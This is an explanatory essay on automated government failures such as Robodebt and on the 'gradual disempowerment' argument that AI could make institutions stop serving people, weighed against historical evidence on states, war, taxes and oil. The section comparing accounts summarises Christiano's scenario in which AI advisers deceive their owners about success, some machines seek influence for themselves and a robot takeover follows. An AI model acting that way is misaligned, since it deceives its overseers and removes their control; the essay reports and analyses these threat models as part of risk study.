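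The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would need a change in the law, but the proposal that ministers approved did not mention this. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who brought the proposal to the cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission also heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts.

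According to the Federal Court, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay what it had collected and drop the rest. A class action settlement, which the court approved in 2021, added A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 per person. After the Royal Commission revealed how much officials had known, the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

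Full automation has worked better in Austria. Since 2015, most parents have not needed to apply for family allowance when a child is born there. The civil registry sends the birth record to the finance ministry, whose system checks whether the family qualifies and starts the payments. If information is missing, officials write to the parents. The computer decides the straightforward cases alone, as it did in Australia, but the rule is simple and the data contain the facts needed to apply it. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because a family that the system misses can still apply, whereas debt collectors could pursue an Australian over a false debt.

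Successes like this are probably more common than the famous cases suggest. Public inquiries usually examine failures, so anyone who judges automated government by its scandals will think it worse than it is. But Robodebt produced wrong debts for about four years before the government stopped it, and some faulty systems may never attract an inquiry.

### Machines on the ballot

No government has yet let a machine make the rules itself, but several people have asked voters to. In 2001 a group of Polish artists campaigned for a virtual president, Wiktoria Cukt, under the slogan "Politicians are unnecessary". In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in the Tokyo area, with a robot as the face of his campaign. In Britain's 2024 general election, "AI Steve" stood in Brighton Pavilion and won 179 votes. The legal candidate was Steve Endacott, a businessman who promised to vote in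 parliament the way local people told the chatbot they wanted him to.

Voters therefore had to trust that the machine would report their views accurately and that Endacott would follow it. In Japan, a small party called Path to Rebirth announced in 2025 that AI would be its leader, but it too needed a person to hold the post officially. We can learn little from these campaigns about how a machine would govern, because none of them won and some were closer to art or publicity than to serious attempts to win office.

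In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said that VIC ("virtual integrated citizen"), an assistant he had built on ChatGPT, would help him do the job. During the campaign OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, cut off his access for breaking its rules on political use. That may have been the right decision, but if Miller had already been mayor and using VIC as promised, a private company in another state could have removed the city's decision-maker without a vote, or changed the city's decisions by updating the model.

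### Who held the power, and who answered for it

In all these cases, people decided what the machine should look for and what would happen to those it picked out. A Dutch official chose to include citizenship in the risk score, and Australian ministers wanted savings from the welfare budget. Sceptics can fairly conclude that these were old-fashioned failures of government in which the computer played a minor part. Bureaucracies ruined innocent people long before they had software, and harsh rules also do harm when people apply them.

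But automation gave ministers more power over benefit recipients than they would otherwise have had. The Australian agency would have needed many more staff to raise 20,000 debts a week by hand, and those staff would have spoken to the people concerned and looked at their payslips. Some would have noticed that the debts were false, and they might have complained, leaked documents or quietly closed the cases. Automation removed both the expense of these staff and the risk that they would expose or resist what was happening.

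Handing decisions to machines also made blame harder to assign. The Albanian court's ruling on Diella sensibly holds that whoever has the legal power to decide remains responsible for what an AI system does in the process, as *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports. This settles who has to answer in court, but it is less useful for finding who was at fault when the people who know about a problem lack the authority to stop it. In Australia, some lawyers knew that averaging was unlawful but could not stop it, while ministers who could have stopped it said that officials had never told them.

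In 2024 an inquiry found that 12 Australian public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left the public service. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and reversed that decision only in February 2025. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021. A year later its prime minister, Mark Rutte, was leading a new government of the same four parties. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. Taxpayers, including the parents the tax authority had wronged, ultimately paid the fine.

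## Why might institutions stop serving people they no longer need?

Australia's government eventually dropped Robodebt and repaid what it had collected. The people it had wronged could vote, sue and talk to journalists, and the country also needed them to work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen to such corrections if AI did most of the work. Their answer rests largely on implicit alignment, which means that institutions have a reason to treat people well as long as they need them.

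The argument is a chain of reasoning and is not based on an experiment. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view.

### The six claims

Some of the claims can be tested against evidence about the past and present, but others are inferences about a world that does not exist yet.

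1. Societal systems such as economies and states respond to what people do, and they produce results that shape everyone's future. At present those results suit people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. (Empirical)
2. Two things keep the systems aligned with people: deliberate steering, through votes and purchases, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought. (Empirical)
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want. (Inference)
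4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people (empirical), and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do (inference).
5. The systems affect one another (empirical), so when one goes wrong it can make the others worse (inference).
6. If several go wrong together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. (Inference)

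It is generous to say that institutions serve people "fairly well" today. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts nearly the whole argument but thinks that institutions often do a terrible job, and that people get by because modern societies have so much to spare. Dictators have treated whole populations badly even while they needed them to work and fight. Being needed does protect people, but never completely, and losing that protection might change less in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

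The inferences are harder to check, because no large economy has ever run without human work.

### Protection that nobody has to ask for

Suppose a city runs early buses to its poorest district because the hospital needs its cleaners at six in the morning. No councillor campaigned for those buses, and the cleaners may never have asked for them. In this example of implicit alignment, the cleaners get a decent bus service because other people need them to arrive.

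The argument relies mainly on implicit alignment because explicit alignment partly depends on it. A vote changes policy only if officials carry out the result. They do so for several reasons, including the law, their own convictions, and the fact that a public they ignored could strike, stop paying taxes or refuse to cooperate. If voting alone were enough, people could vote to keep their power whatever AI did to the job market, and the argument would fail at its third claim.

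Governments' need for their people is easy to overlook because every large society has needed most of its people to farm, fight or work in factories and offices. Nobody has watched a government decide how to treat a population it could do without. Governments also usually have both practical and moral reasons for the same policies. A government that builds schools may believe in education and also want skilled taxpayers. An observer cannot tell how much each motive contributes, and governments prefer to mention the nobler one. The motives are easiest to tell apart in states that live on oil revenue rather than taxes.

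### The economy

Employers pay wages because they need work done, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. This gives people influence as workers and as customers, and most people need a job to have either. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the workers they displaced moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different, because it could learn the new tasks too, perhaps sooner than the workers.

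Suppose a company that repairs flats replaces its schedulers with AI, then its accountants, then its managers. Each change lowers its costs, and a rival that keeps its staff loses contracts. As other employers do the same, fewer households can afford repairs, so the company starts to maintain data centres instead. It has nothing against tenants, and its AI systems work as ordered, but tenants are now a smaller part of its business.

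The claim that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively also applies here. A betting company earns a great deal from customers who cannot stop betting. An employee who phones one of them may feel sorry for him and leave out part of the script, or may tell a journalist what the script contains. A system built to maximise revenue will do neither, so replacing the employee with one makes the company better at exploiting these customers.

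*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that when wages fall, the people who own companies and land could receive nearly all the income that no longer goes to workers. Most people would still lose economic influence, because they own little.

### Culture

Ideas and habits spread from person to person, and those that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian movement that settled in America in the 1770s, forbade its members to have sex. It could grow only by conversion and adoption, and it has dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of selection has limited how much cultures could harm their members, because a culture needed enough people alive and productive to pass it on.

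A movement that told its followers to give up work and have no children would once have run short of money and members. AI loosens this limit because it can make songs, arguments and companions, and can also choose which of them people see. If machines wrote the movement's material and ran its organisation, it could keep growing while its followers' lives fell apart. Once AI systems learn from one another's output, an idea can also spread among them without being useful to anybody.

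People also learn to distrust a harmful fashion by watching what happens to those who adopt it, which can take years. Software can try thousands of versions of a message in a day and keep whichever holds attention longest, so the fashion may change several times before anyone learns to distrust it.

This part of the argument is clear about how AI could remove an old limit on culture, but less clear about what would then push culture towards harm, since people would still choose much of what they read and watch. Ideas that people disliked would have to spread some other way, for example because a powerful company or government benefited from spreading them.

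### The state

States affect people most directly, because they can tax them, imprison them and send them to war. They have also depended on people for at least three things: money, force and making the law work.

A state that wants revenue has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, educated and at work. That reason could weaken if AI companies paid most of the tax. As a made-up example, suppose that 80 of every 100 units of revenue come from taxes on citizens' wages and purchases. If the state neglects its schools, clinics and courts, citizens produce a quarter less, and the state loses 20 units. If only 20 units came from citizens, the same neglect would cost the state 5 units.

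Whether a state gains by neglecting people also depends on what it costs to look after them. If the schools, clinics and courts cost 10 units, a state that cared about nothing except revenue would reason as follows:

| Revenue from citizens' work | Loss if the state neglects them | Cost of looking after them | Gain from looking after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
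| 20 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Such a state would look after its citizens as long as their work brought in more than 40 units. If their work brought in less, the state would save money by closing the schools.

In this example, what matters is how much revenue citizens' work brings in, not its share of the total. If AI raised total revenue to 400 units while citizens' work still brought in 80, their share would fall from 80% to 20%, but neglect would still cost the state 20 units and the schools would still pay for themselves. People lose this protection when AI reduces what they earn. They could also lose it when AI gives the state a better investment. If spending 10 units on data centres returned 30 units of revenue, a state short of money would build those first.

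*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a happier possibility, in which AI makes the economy grow, the state collects more tax, and it spends the money on education, health and courts, which help the economy grow further. A state with 400 units could afford to spend 10 of them on its citizens. But it might have no financial reason to pay for things like clinics, and whether it did would then depend on voters and on officials' consciences.

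Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial. He recalls the controversy over the American politician Mitt Romney's 2012 remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no income tax, though they could still vote. He puts more weight on what people can do to a government that goes too far, such as striking or rebelling.

The state depends on people to use force. A president who wants troops to clear a square needs officers who pass on the order and soldiers who obey it, some of whom may have relatives in the crowd. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn the protesters. A sensible president considers this before giving the order, so the chance of refusal protects people even when nobody refuses. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this protection as it takes over surveillance, policing and combat. A ruler with enough armed drones needs only the technicians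 who maintain them, and may later not need the technicians either.

Developers could build drones that refuse unlawful orders, but a government that controlled the developers could change which orders the drones refuse. When an army relies on soldiers, the decision to refuse is spread over thousands of people whom nobody can reprogram. The benefit officials whom Robodebt made unnecessary were a similar check, though the stakes were lower, because their decisions were also spread over many people who could not be reprogrammed.

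Law protects people partly because they can use it. A tenant can read a rule, or find a lawyer who can, and form some idea of what a judge will do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems draft, interpret and apply the laws, until people need AI to find out what the law is. This could happen for good reasons. A tax code that adjusted each household's rate every week to its circumstances might be fairer than any existing one. But a household that thought its rate was wrong would need one AI system to challenge another's decision, and members of parliament voting on an amendment would also need AI to understand it.

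*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people still vote and hold formal authority, but automated processes determine what happens. Institutions reach this state by treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypassing it. Each time they do, people lose some of the expertise and social standing they would need to object the next time.

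### Richer and less powerful

People could lose influence even as they become better off, which is relative disempowerment. Suppose, with invented figures, that households spend 60 of every 100 units in an economy, and companies and the state spend the rest. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, and household spending doubles to 120 units out of 1,000. At unchanged prices, families can buy twice as much as before, and they would probably call this a boom. But their share of spending has fallen from 60% to 12%, so producers have less reason to consider what they want.

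The loss becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need to live. Suppose a family's income doubled from 60 units to 120, but data centre operators outbid farmers for land, water and energy, and this tripled the price of everything households buy. The 120 units would buy only what 40 used to, so the family would be a third poorer than before.

In this example, prices triple because nobody stops them. A government that still answered to its citizens could reserve farmland for food or cap the price of electricity. Absolute disempowerment therefore requires both the economy and the state to have failed people.

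### Repairs that shift the burden

When one system fails, people usually turn to another. If wages fall, they look to the state to redistribute income. If the state becomes indifferent, they hope that democratic values and a free press will correct it, and if those decay, they may ask for laws to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens all these systems at the same time and for the same reason, so each of these reasonable responses puts more strain on a system that is already getting weaker.

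Redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose a household gets 90% of its income from wages and 10% from the state, and AI reverses those proportions. A one-fifth cut in state payments would then reduce the household's income by 18%, up from 2% before. The payments would keep the family fed, but the family would have a new reason to fear its government and less power to deter it from making cuts.

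The source of a government's revenue can add to the problem. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that legislatures should tax the use of AI early, before governments lose their incentive to care for citizens. Such a tax might be the best way to pay for redistribution, but it would also make the state depend on AI revenue, and the paper predicts that this dependence will weaken the incentive.

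Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If this wins them laws that allow more replacement, they have more to spend on both. Public opinion may also shift without their efforts, because people who spend their days with AI colleagues and companions might come to think of limits on AI as unkind or old-fashioned.

A loop like this doesn't have to run out of control. If each unit of influence the companies gain produces another half a unit in the next round, the gains shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and their total never exceeds 2. If each unit instead produces 1.1 units, the gains grow every round until something outside the loop stops them. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that such loops exist, but they don't measure how strong the loops are, so we cannot tell from their argument which of these futures to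 expect.

### Could people take the power back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Depending on machines does not by itself meet this standard, since people routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the rules.

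Kulveit and colleagues think the standard could still be met, because people would need influence to regain it. To regain control of an economy run by AI, they would need money, a government that responded to them, some agreement about what had gone wrong, and experts who could manage without AI. By then they might be short of all of these. Competition would make it even harder, since a country that went back to human managers would expect to fall behind rivals that did not.

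*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of one part of this, the loss of skill. It assumes that people learn by building on skills they already have, that learning takes practice, and that people forget what they do not use. The model has two stable outcomes: people keep their abilities, or they depend on AI. The shift from the first to the second happens abruptly, when AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale. Recovery is extremely slow because people with almost no skill have almost nothing to build on. In the model, occasional AI failures benefit people by forcing them to practise.

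The 0.85 figure comes from the model's equations, so it may not hold in a real office. People have also sometimes recovered lost skills through books or foreign teachers. But the model helps explain why a council that has lost the skills to run its own housing policy could not regain them by advertising a few jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of influence could lead to human extinction if people also lost the resources they need to survive. Keeping eight billion people alive takes a large part of the world's farmland and fresh water, and a great deal of energy. If no powerful institution had a reason to reserve these for people, competition could gradually move them to other uses, even if nobody wanted people to die. Kulveit and colleagues would consider a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably, because humanity could no longer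 choose its own future.

The word "gradual" may also be misleading. Mowshowitz thinks the whole process might take only a few years, and that it could become irreversible well before people were in physical danger.

### The weakest step

The sixth claim requires much more than the others, because several systems must fail together in every powerful country, for everybody, and permanently. The weakest step is from most people losing power to everyone losing it. The tax example explains why a ruler might neglect citizens who brought in little revenue, but not why the ruler would lose power too if the machines obeyed. On this evidence, a small group of owners and officials controlling everything seems at least as likely as a world that no human controls.

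Mowshowitz offers a premise that would close the gap, and notes that the paper does not state it. He expects owners to supervise their AI systems less and less, because those who stop to check will lose to those who don't. In an 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares owners to kings. Kings began by owning everything and ended as figureheads with very little freedom to act, so formal ownership does not guarantee control.

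The premise is more convincing for traders than for the leaders of great powers and top AI companies. A trader who examines every order will lose to one who doesn't, and there are thousands of traders, so they could hardly agree to slow down. The great powers and leading AI companies are few enough that their leaders could meet in one room, and each leader would have a strong personal interest in not becoming a figurehead.

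The argument also assumes that people will put up little resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers wrecked threshing machines two decades later. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance in future, because many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. A single worldwide outcome also looks unlikely, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

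How much resistance protects people depends on when it happens. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers did win limits on AI, but they did so by striking while the studios still needed them. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone. Resistance would therefore work best early, when most people might still be getting richer and see little reason to resist. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues barely discuss open conflict and assume that security forces with AI would contain a revolt. That assumption is plausible once those forces no longer need soldiers, but a revolt could come sooner.

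### Institutions that break and machines that chase the wrong goal

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, institutions fail people because the institutions themselves break down. In one version, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals have used poorly protected household devices to get into other systems. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments, busy with their own crises, cannot organise a joint response.

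To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. Those connections make a worldwide collapse more plausible, but people might still be able to rebuild after one.

In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the power stations could run perfectly while most of the electricity went to machines that do nothing for people. A society undergoing this gradual disempowerment might therefore have excellent statistics, whereas one heading for Kasirzadeh's collapse would suffer more and more breakdowns and lose trust in what it read.

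Christiano's *What failure looks like* also describes a decline hidden by excellent statistics, but in its scenario the machines pursue the wrong goals. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their AI advisers only persuade them that they are succeeding. Some states try to slow down and fall behind economically and militarily.

The example of a housing office shows how Christiano's account differs from the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. If the office wants to prevent homelessness and its program learns to keep homeless people out of the records, the program has failed the office, as in Christiano's account. If the office wants to spend less and its program lawfully refuses claims, the program does what the office wants but fails the tenants. Better AI alignment would fix the first problem and could make the second worse.

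| Account | Why people lose influence | Do AI systems do what their owners want? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions need them less | They may | Institutions keep running, but not for people |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | Some do, in the hands of criminals or governments, and some malfunction | A shock sets off a collapse |
| *What failure looks like*, slow half | Machines pursue goals that are easy to measure | No | Good figures, and no clear moment of failure |
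| *What failure looks like*, sudden half | Some machines seek influence for themselves | Only until a crisis | Many systems fail at once |

The sudden scenario could also follow the slow one. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained that readers would conclude that no robot army ever seizes control. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow the slow phase, perhaps within about a year, but had focused on the slow phase because it was people's last chance to act. The essay describes military leaders who give an order one day and find that nothing happens. Kulveit and colleagues worry that soldiers replaced by machines could no longer refuse a bad order from their leaders. An army without soldiers would also have nobody to step in if the machines stopped obeying.

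## Does history show that states serve people because they need them?

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on an interpretation of history. Kulveit and colleagues believe that states became more responsive to ordinary people because the states came to depend on them for taxes, soldiers and skilled work. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

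Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, suggests that industrialisation helped democracy to spread, and that automation could reverse this by making people's labour less valuable. Garfinkel also notes that in earlier centuries, the few states with democratic elements tended to lose them as they expanded or fell under larger states. But rulers may also have shared power because they feared a revolution, or because rival politicians wanted new supporters. If fear was the main reason, a population that nobody needed could still protect itself as long as it could revolt.

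### War, taxes and bargaining

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of states' dependence on their people in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers who could not fight lost territory to their rivals. As armies grew and guns and fortresses became more expensive, rulers needed more money, recruits and food. Their subjects hid what they had, rioted or refused to pay. Crushing every refusal was expensive too, so rulers bargained. They accepted courts that protected property and assemblies that voted on taxes, and much later they provided pensions. These institutions were by-products of bargaining by rulers who mostly wanted to win wars.

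How much a ruler conceded depended on what people could withhold. Dutch merchants could move their money elsewhere, so anyone who wanted to tax them had to negotiate. The Russian state also needed its peasants, but they could not easily leave or bargain, and the tsars let landlords force them to work.

The Black Death showed this difference on a larger scale. It killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-14th century, which made the surviving workers more valuable everywhere. In England, wages rose despite laws against it, and serfdom slowly disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to the labor shortage by tying peasants more tightly to the land. American planters needed the people they enslaved. The United Arab Emirates could not run without foreigners, who make up nearly nine in ten of its residents, yet it gives them almost no political rights. Duvenaud's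 remark is therefore too optimistic about the past, because people benefit from being useful when they can also refuse to work, leave or fight back.

Researchers also dispute the part war played. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders try to maximise their resources regardless of foreign competition, because they face rivals at home. On that view, rulers would have extracted all they could from their subjects even in peacetime, though they might still have had to bargain with them. Tilly's evidence is European, and Spruyt points out in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that states elsewhere formed much faster and under heavy outside pressure, so the same sequence of war, taxes and concessions need not have occurred there.

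### Soldiers, pupils and voters

If dependence led states to share power, the vote should have spread when governments needed mass armies, and in several countries it did. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901. Campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one gun", and parliament gave nearly all men the vote in 1909. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to the roughly 40% of men who still lacked it and to most women over 30. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War also raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not.

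In other countries, the right to vote did not closely follow the state's need for soldiers. Prussia conscripted men for a century while its voting system gave the rich far more weight than the poor. Britain widened the franchise three times in the 19th century without conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was not fighting a major war. Switzerland has long required men to serve, but women could not vote in national elections there until 1971.

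Armies also became less dependent on conscripts, which is a better test. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and most of western Europe followed over the next four decades. None of these countries took the vote away from the young men their armies no longer needed. This counts against a simple link between military service and the right to vote, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the same governments still needed those men to work and pay taxes.

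The connection between war and schooling is more consistent. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion and co-authors, 2019) studied about 150 years of European data and a larger set of countries since 1945, and found that states invested more in education when they faced military threats. France made primary school free and compulsory in the decade or so after Prussia defeated it. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that invested in education because they needed skilled people, and became democracies about two generations later.

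But a government can educate people for its own purposes. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that most countries expanded primary schooling before they became democratic, often after internal conflict convinced rulers that children should learn obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan to show that states built schools because they depended on their citizens. Her research supports that, but it also suggests that dependence gives a state reason to mould people as well as serve them. A government run by machines would have less reason to do either if it no longer needed obedient workers.

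### Revolution and rivalry

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites gave up power to prevent a revolution. They first ask why the rich, if they were afraid of the poor, didn't offer them money and keep the vote to themselves.

Suppose workers can threaten a revolution only one year in five, when a war or a famine has weakened the army. The elite can raise at most 20 units to buy them off that year. In the four quiet years it has no reason to pay, so workers can expect an average of only 4 units a year. If they think a revolution would bring them 6 a year, they will revolt anyway. The elite would be willing to promise 10 units every year, but workers would not believe it. Giving workers the vote solves this because they can then vote themselves the 10 units in quiet years too.

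Some of the evidence is good. In 1830 English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned barns. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck mapped these riots and found that constituencies close to them elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The riots therefore helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote mostly to middle-class people. The labourers themselves had to wait until the 1880s.

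Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain why elites might extend the vote even without a threat of revolt. When few people can vote, politicians win by doing favours for small groups. With many voters this becomes too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things everybody can use, such as clean water. Most of the existing elite may prefer that, and so vote to extend the franchise out of self-interest. British cities did spend heavily on sanitation as the electorate grew.

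Britain's 1867 Reform Act fits both explanations. The year before, crowds had broken down the railings of Hyde Park during a banned demonstration for the vote. But Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a more generous law than their Liberal rivals had proposed, partly to outmanoeuvre them. Historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered.

AI would not affect all these motives equally. A better-equipped police force could remove rulers' fear of revolution even while the economy still needed workers, but politicians who needed votes might go on competing for them as long as elections were held. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Acemoglu and others in which governments weigh redistribution, repression and the regulation of automation. In the model, more automation makes repression more worthwhile, and vice versa.

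### What oil does to governments

No past state has been able to do without its people's work, but some have come close to doing without their taxes. In a rentier state, the government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, those with oil revenue should listen less.

Ross (2001) tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. The study compared each country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale with its oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. It allowed for income, the share of Muslims in the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier level of democracy. Oil exports lowered the score by about 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were worth about 45% of the economy. The effect also appeared outside the Middle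 East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not.

Ross considered three mechanisms and found at least some support for each. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people demand less of them. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. And growth from oil may not bring the education and new kinds of work that tend to make people want democracy. Jordan's experience supports the first mechanism, because its people pressed harder for representation when foreign aid and money from Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s. But the political scientist John Waterbury objected that heavy taxes in the Middle East had historically caused revolts, not demands for democracy.

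Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia was undemocratic before anyone found oil there, so comparing countries may lead researchers to blame oil for a lack of democracy that predates it. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data on 168 countries going back as far as 1800, and also compared oil producers with similar neighbours that had little oil. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. In many versions of the analysis, the effect on democracy was slightly positive.

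Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that this long period mixes two situations. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and prices soared, so the money went to rulers. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around that time, they found that oil had since made autocracies less likely to become democratic. This fits the theory well, since oil frees a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the revenue.

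Kevin Tsui studied oil discoveries, whose size depends mostly on geology rather than politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq had, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) analyzed dictatorships and democracies separately, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dependence on resources made dictatorships less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

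That difference explains much of the dispute. If oil mostly keeps dictators in power, a dictatorship with oil will look the same year after year. A researcher who follows it over time may see no effect, even though it might have become a democracy without oil.

Oil also affects living standards less predictably than it affects democracy. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money. *Position*, the paper on taxing the use of AI, is therefore wrong to say that most Omanis live in abject poverty.

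Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers were generous because they faced a serious threat of revolt. A Marxist-led rebellion was under way in the south when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. The rulers did not need most Omanis to produce oil, but they had reason to fear them. This is reassuring if people will still be able to frighten their governments, but they may not be if machines can put down a rebellion.

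### Norway found oil late

Norway is the exception usually cited. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13% of its economy, which put it one place above Iran in Ross's list of states reliant on oil. It has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil revenue, held more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian.

One reason is that Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and an active press when companies found large quantities of oil off its coast in 1969. Voters could therefore punish a government that stole or wasted the money. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic after finding oil, but those that already had a high level of democracy did not. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry,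 finds it hard to say how far countries in other circumstances could copy Norway.

Botswana shows that a mineral-dependent country can be democratic without being rich first. Its diamonds put it at the top of Ross's list of states reliant on non-fuel minerals, yet it has held competitive elections since 1966, when it became independent. In 2024, voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

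Norway shows that a democracy can survive when its government receives a lot of money that does not come from its people's work. But that money is only about 30% of the government's revenue, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay high taxes. We can therefore learn little from Norway about a democracy whose government hardly needs its citizens' money.

### Competition between states

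A government might want to keep relying on its people but fear that rivals will overtake it. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), MacInnes and co-authors connect the internal structure of states to technology and competition. "Anarchy" here means that there is no world government above states, so each has to look after its own security. When factories and mass armies decided wars, states with educated and cooperative citizens had an advantage, and others had reason to copy them. If AI gives the advantage to states that involve people less, the same pressure could work against democracy.

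*Technological Change and the International System* offers some evidence for the pressure. It examines two hundred years of history and finds that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, because leaders fear attack or coercion. But countries that adopted railways or electricity did not all have to adopt the same constitution. And since 1945 conquest has very rarely eliminated a recognised state, so a country can keep somewhat inefficient institutions for a long time. A democracy that fell slightly behind because it kept people in charge might lose influence abroad without having to give up its elections.

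Duvenaud suggests a more direct way AI could make democracy a handicap. Today most people have jobs, so they cannot block roads every day. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and AI helped them organise, he thinks a state that tolerated all their protests would collapse. Governments would then restrict civil liberties, because unemployed citizens would be too disruptive and governments would no longer need them to move about freely for work. This assumes that most people without jobs would become activists, but few retired people use their free time to block roads.

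### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the argument about oil states to AI. It argues that once states and companies earn their income from AI, they gain little by investing in people. People then have less money to back their demands, which gives states and companies even less reason to invest in them.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the curse had begun. The measure is useful but incomplete, because Norway's 30% has done little harm. The share therefore matters less than who controls the money and whether people still earn enough to tax.

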